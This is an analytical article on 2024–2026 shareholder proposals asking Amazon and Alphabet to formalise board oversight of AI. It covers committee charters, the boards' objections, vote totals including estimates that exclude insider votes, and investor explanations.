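Under either design, shareholders would know which directors were responsible for AI. A dedicated committee makes this clearer, because its members could not use their many other subjects as an excuse. Shareholders would still have to track its membership. For instance, the 2026 letter about Patricia Stonesifer quoted by PRI concerned the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee's work over the past year, but by then Amazon's proxy statement listed her on a different committee.

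Duplication is the clearest weakness of the AFL-CIO's design. Trillium avoided most of it by choosing a committee that already oversaw Alphabet's major risks.

Amazon's argument about its peers also applies only to proposals for a new committee. The board did not name the peers, but its claim could be true even if they included Microsoft, which had put responsible AI in the charter of a committee that had other duties too. Trillium was asking Alphabet for the same kind of charter wording, so Amazon's argument would not have helped Alphabet.

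Even against the AFL-CIO, the point is fairly weak. Board oversight of AI was new in 2024, so few companies could be expected to have built special structures for it. Amazon also called itself "a leader in" responsible AI, which weakens its objection to adopting such a structure before other companies.

The AFL-CIO's proposal would probably have been stronger if it had asked Amazon to add AI to the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee's charter. That would have named the responsible directors with almost no added burden, and the board could not have called it an extra committee. The proposal would also have needed to say who handles AI in hiring, since the charter excludes workforce matters.

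### Amazon's presentation and its current charters

Trillium answered Alphabet's board in an exempt solicitation, but the AFL-CIO does not appear to have filed one. *The 2024 Amazon Proposals* (2024), an investor guide from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), links to an exempt solicitation for a proposal on customer due diligence. For Item 16, it has only a recorded statement by Isaiah Thomas of the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union. The AFL-CIO therefore seems not to have given a detailed written answer to the claims Amazon's board made about duplication and peers.

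Before the vote, which the AFL-CIO lost, Amazon mostly repeated its opposition statement in a May slide presentation, *2024 Annual Meeting of Shareholders Investor Outreach* (2024). It said in general terms that many shareholder proposals cost more than they are worth, but gave no estimate for an AI committee.

One slide did add new information, listing "AI-related human rights risks" among the responsibilities of the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. This was close to what the AFL-CIO wanted to know, though a slide is a poor substitute for a charter. It also made the hiring example more confusing, because a discriminatory hiring tool is an AI-related human rights risk, but the charter assigns workforce matters elsewhere.

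The presentation also promoted a new director, Andrew Ng, as a global leader in AI with more than 200 research papers. Ng had joined the Leadership Development and Compensation Committee in April 2024. That committee was a sensible place to question a hiring tool, but his assignment left one of the board's leading AI experts off the committee named on the slide.

Amazon still has the same four committees and no AI committee. The charters of the Audit Committee and the Leadership Development and Compensation Committee do not mention AI, although each committee must review its charter at least once a year. The duties listed in the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee's charter do not include AI either. Amazon's *Governance Documents* page does not include the Security Committee's charter, so outsiders can't check it.

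Amazon has become more specific in its proxy statements, however. In 2026 it said that the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee oversees risks related to "responsible AI development and AI governance", and that the committee had reviewed Amazon's approach to both in the past year. Neither statement appeared in 2024. Amazon has assigned AI to an existing committee, roughly as Trillium wanted Alphabet to do, except that Amazon has not put it in the committee's charter. The committee also chooses directors and oversees sustainability, and it met four times in 2025, down from seven in 2023.

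## How did shareholders vote, and what did investors say?

Shareholders voted on the Amazon proposal on 22 May 2024 and on the Alphabet proposal on 7 June, and rejected both by wide margins. Companies report such results to the SEC on a Form 8-K. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2024) and Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) give these totals:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
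| Amazon: new committee on AI | 729,956,170 | 6,791,566,706 | 70,788,539 | 9.7% |
| Alphabet: AI in the committee charter | 934,927,468 | 11,693,251,050 | 24,277,757 | 7.4% |

Support here means votes for a proposal divided by all votes for and against it. By this measure, Alphabet's totals match the 7.40 percent that PRI lists. Alphabet also counts abstentions as votes against when it decides whether a proposal has passed, which lowers the figure to 7.39 percent. Neither calculation includes shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions.

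By this measure the Amazon proposal did slightly better, but the Alphabet proposal was probably more popular among shareholders outside the two companies.

### Taking out the insiders' votes

With their ten-vote Class B shares, Alphabet's insiders can defeat any proposal on their own. To estimate how everyone else voted, one can subtract the insiders' votes:

outside support = F / (F + A − B)

F is the number of votes for the proposal, A the number against and B the number held by insiders. The formula assumes that insiders cast all of their votes against the proposal, as the board recommended. If some of them voted in favour or did not vote, outside support was lower than the formula gives.

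Alphabet does not publish results by share class, but another filer's estimate makes it possible to work out B. Open MIC, a nonprofit, led a proposal on AI misinformation at the same meeting. In Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), it put support for that proposal at 45.7 percent once insiders' votes were removed. The proposal received 2.22 billion votes for and 10.40 billion against, so Open MIC must have subtracted about 7.76 billion. For Trillium's proposal, in billions of votes, that gives:

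0.935 / (0.935 + 11.693 − 7.76) = 0.19, or 19 percent

A second method treats all Class B shares as held by insiders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) uses this method and counts 8.36 billion Class B votes in 2026. Using the same number for 2024 raises support for Trillium's proposed amendment to about 22 percent of outside votes.

Outside shareholders could not have passed the proposal even if they had all voted for it. By the first estimate, they cast about 4.9 billion votes, and the proposal needed about 6.3 billion.

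Amazon gives each share one vote, so removing the founder's votes changes the result much less than at Alphabet. Jeff Bezos holds just over 9 percent of the company, according to *Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026). A 2025 estimate that excluded his shares put support for a similar AI proposal about a seventh higher than the official result. Outside shareholders had enough votes to pass the 2024 proposal, but the same adjustment puts their support at only about 11 percent.

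The largest fund managers must mostly have voted against the proposal for an AI committee or not voted on it. BlackRock, Fidelity, State Street and Vanguard together own more than 21 percent of Amazon, according to Grogan-Fenn. If they owned about as much in 2024, they had more than twice as many votes as the proposal received.

Most of Trillium's supporters at Alphabet also chose not to vote against the directors on the Audit and Compliance Committee. Roger Ferguson, the chair, received only 146 million votes against his re-election, and Martin Chávez received 91 million. The third member, Robin Washington, received 1.7 billion, but anger about AI would presumably have increased the votes against the other two as well.

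### Why did requests for reports do better?

Two other AI proposals on the same Alphabet ballot won more than twice as much support as Trillium's. Open MIC's proposal, which asked for an annual report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, received 17.61 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*. The other, described in PRI's *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, asked for an independent study of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights. It received 18.56 percent, or about 48 percent of outside votes.

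At least 1.29 billion votes therefore supported the misinformation report but not the charter amendment. Very few shareholders abstained on the amendment, so nearly all of those votes must have gone against it. No single investor can account for the gap. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside shareholder, had 2.5 percent of Alphabet's voting power in 2026, or about 350 million votes.

Proxy advisers may explain the result, since many institutions follow their recommendations. The votes might have looked much like this if ISS or Glass Lewis had backed the reports and opposed the amendment. This is only a guess, because both firms sell their advice to clients and don't generally publish it.

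Amazon's results suggest a more general explanation, that shareholders are more willing to ask a board for information than to tell it how to organise itself. All three proposals for new committees at Amazon received less support than two requests for reports on how customers use the company's technology.

| 2024 proposal | Support |
| --- | --- |
| **Alphabet** | |
| AI in the committee charter | 7.4% |
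| Report on AI misinformation | 17.6% |
| Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 18.6% |
| **Amazon** | |
| Committee on the financial impact of policy positions | 0.6% |
| Committee on public policy | 6.6% |
| Committee on AI | 9.7% |
| Report on customer due diligence | 16.8% |
| Report on customers' use of certain technologies | 19.1% |

The comparison is rough because the proposals differ in both subject and form. But the gap in support between the AI oversight proposals and the proposals for technology reports is similar at both companies, so it is hard to attribute to anything specific to Trillium or Alphabet.

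The boards' main argument also hurt the oversight proposals more than it hurt the request for a report on misinformation. An investor who believed that Alphabet's directors already oversaw AI would see little point in amending a charter to say so, but could still learn something from the report.

The proposals asking for reports also addressed more specific problems than Trillium's did. Open MIC pointed to elections due in 2024 in the United States, India and Mexico. The advertising proposal concerned the business that brought in about 80 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. Trillium cited a looser collection of product failures and press reports, and asked investors to connect them to the wording of a charter.

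### What investors said about the charter

PRI lets investors announce their votes, and they can give reasons. Six investors announced votes on Trillium's proposal, all in favour. Four of them, including Rothschild & Co Asset Management and the Spanish insurer VidaCaixa, gave no explanation. Whitley Asset Management wrote that putting board oversight in writing "could provide clarity and promote accountability".

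EdenTree Investment Management gave the fullest reason. It called AI a material risk and said the proposal would "codify AI oversight already being performed by the audit committee". EdenTree thus accepted the board's claim that this oversight already existed.

Nearly the same text is listed as EdenTree's reason for supporting the misinformation report. EdenTree or PRI probably copied it there by mistake, since that proposal did not ask Alphabet to codify anything. The text gives one firm's opinion, and about four-fifths of outside votes were cast the other way.

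These statements don't explain the gap in support between the charter amendment and the two report proposals, because all six investors supported all three. It would help to know why some investors supported a report but rejected the charter amendment, but none of them appears on PRI's page.

### The AFL-CIO tries again at Amazon

In 2025 the AFL-CIO asked Amazon's board to commission an independent assessment of how the board and its committees oversaw the human rights risks of AI, and to publish the findings, instead of requesting a new committee. PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC* shows that the AFL-CIO kept the hiring tool and the drone contract as examples but left out its weakest example, Alexa's false claims about the 2020 election.

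This request was better than the one in 2024. Amazon could no longer object that an extra committee would duplicate the others, and an outside assessor might have noticed that Amazon's committee charters divide responsibility for a discriminatory hiring tool. The request also came closer to asking for the kind of disclosure shareholders tend to support.

The proposal that did not call for a new committee received 10.27 percent of the vote, only slightly more than the one that did. ICCR, which lists the AFL-CIO as the lead filer, puts support at 11.8 percent excluding the founder's shares. If investors had objected mainly to creating a committee, support would probably have risen more. They seem to have had little interest in the board's oversight of AI, however the AFL-CIO framed it.

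However, 2025 was a bad year for shareholder proposals at Amazon. A request for a report on warehouse working conditions received 31 percent of the vote in 2024. A similar one in 2025 received a little over 22 percent, which was still the best result for a shareholder proposal on that year's ballot. That makes a small rise more impressive, and the softer wording may have helped.

Of the investors who declared their votes to PRI, Anima Sgr supported the assessment because it would help Amazon and its shareholders judge whether the company's policies worked. Kutxabank Gestion, which had backed Trillium's amendment the year before, opposed the assessment without giving a reason.

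The result was also below the 15 percent that the SEC requires to resubmit a proposal after two votes on the same subject, so Amazon would have had grounds to exclude a third one in 2026.

### The charter proposal returns to Alphabet

Alphabet's shareholders did not vote on the charter proposal in 2025, though they rejected three requests for studies of AI risks, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). The proposal returned in 2026 with a different filer, when SHARE submitted it for the Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada, together with Parnassus Investments, a US fund manager, and PFA Pension, a Danish pension fund. Trillium's fund instead led a proposal on climate goals at that meeting.

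Like Trillium's proposal, SHARE's new proposal sought to put AI in a committee's charter, and like the AFL-CIO's, it emphasised human rights. The text, in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, asked for "formal oversight on the responsible development and deployment" of AI, including risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would also discuss important matters with the full board, such as regulation and how well Alphabet was carrying out its AI policies.

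SHARE had also fixed a flaw in Trillium's wording by proposing that the committee only review how managers implemented AI policies, not ensure that they did.

SHARE's choice of committee was more questionable. It named the Audit Committee, even though Alphabet had moved oversight of most legal, policy and reputational risks to the new Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The choice was defensible, since the Audit Committee met 13 times in 2025 and large companies that assign AI to a committee often choose audit. The same three directors also sit on both committees. But naming the Audit Committee made it easy for the board to answer that it had just created a committee for such risks.

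The board did give that answer, and added that its members had plenty of technical knowledge. It said the full board oversaw AI with help from three committees: Audit, Risk and Compliance, and Compensation. SHARE noted that Alphabet had not said where the responsibility lay since the reorganisation, so the proposal produced some information before the vote. SHARE replied that a comment prompted by a shareholder proposal is no substitute for a charter, and that spreading AI over several committees makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. The AFL-CIO had much the same dispute with Amazon's board in 2024.

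Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee came out of a lawsuit settlement, and the proposal criticizes the October 2025 charter changes, so it came after them. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gets this order wrong when it credits the proposal with influencing the company because Alphabet created the committee before the vote.

The co-filers gave their reasons in a statement that SHARE published a month before the meeting. Rasmus Bessing of PFA said that other companies had formalised board oversight of AI and that investors expected the same of Alphabet. Marian Macindoe of Parnassus said that a formal duty would help ensure that Alphabet monitored AI risks systematically.

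On 5 June 2026 the proposal received 3.73 percent of the vote, with 461 million votes for and 11.86 billion against. That percentage includes abstentions in the total, but excluding them barely changes it. Support among outside shareholders was about 11.5 percent if all Class B votes count as insider votes, and about 10 percent if only the votes of directors and executives do. By either method, support was about half the 2024 level.

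Support for action on AI misinformation fell by a similar proportion, from 17.61 percent in 2024 to 9.30 percent in 2026, according to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*. In both years, the charter proposal received about 40 percent as much support as the misinformation proposal. This suggests that shareholders had become less supportive of this kind of AI proposal in general, and that neither SHARE's wording nor Alphabet's new committee made much difference.

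Shareholders had not become more supportive of the board on every issue. A proposal to give every share an equal vote got 31 percent in both years. A request from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses to train AI got 12.21 percent in 2026, almost the same as in 2025. A proposal for a report on oversight can still attract three times as many votes as one for a charter amendment.

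The 2026 result is hard to reconcile with a Glass Lewis survey cited in SHARE's letter, in which almost half of the US investors who responded believed that companies should put board oversight of AI in a committee charter or similar document. Surveys of this kind usually count each respondent once, while votes depend on how many shares an investor holds. Some investors may also like the practice in general but see no need to impose it on a board that objects. The proposal received 3.73 percent of the vote, below the lowest of the SEC's thresholds, so Alphabet could exclude a similar one in 2027.

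### What Amazon left off its 2026 ballot

The number of shareholder proposals in Amazon's proxy statement fell from 14 in 2024 to eight in 2025 and four in 2026. Amazon (2026) reported receiving 13 proposals for the 2026 meeting. It excluded seven of them, and the filers withdrew two.

One of the seven was about AI but did not ask for board oversight. Grogan-Fenn writes that it came from the American Baptist Home Mission Society and concerned responsible AI. It appears to be the proposal in PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, which asked whether Amazon's sales of AI and cloud technology were consistent with its Responsible AI Approach. The supporting text cited contracts with the Israeli government and US immigration authorities. Amazon did not describe the two withdrawn proposals, so one may have been about oversight.

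Amazon seems to have excluded the AI proposal for covering the same subject as earlier ones on customer due diligence. Shareholders had voted on those in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 proposal received 16.8 percent, short of the 25 percent required for resubmission after three votes. The company had a reasonable case, because most of the AI proposal's examples were about what customers do with Amazon's products. Grogan-Fenn thought SEC staff might well have agreed if they had still been ruling on such questions. Amazon's claim that two other proposals amounted to "micromanagement" was more contentious.

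In April 2026 five groups, including Oxfam America, SOC Investment Group and the Baptist society, urged shareholders to vote against four directors over the exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) names the directors as Jonathan Rubinstein, Jamie Gorelick, Patricia Stonesifer and Andrew Ng, all current or former members of the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. Rubinstein was the least popular director in 2024, when he received 841 million votes against, more than the AI committee proposal received in favour.

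Ng was an odd target. According to the groups' own account in PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026), the other three had made up the committee over the past year. Ng had since joined, putting one of the board's leading AI experts on the committee that oversees responsible AI. Removing him to protest the exclusions would have weakened the kind of oversight the AFL-CIO had been asking for.

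The asset manager Mirabaud supported the campaign against Rubinstein, calling the omissions "a deterioration in shareholder rights". Amazon (2026) told critics that it had used the same process as in earlier years and had tried, where possible, to reach agreements with filers to withdraw their proposals. Every board nominee received a majority of the votes cast at the May meeting, according to the preliminary results in Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*.
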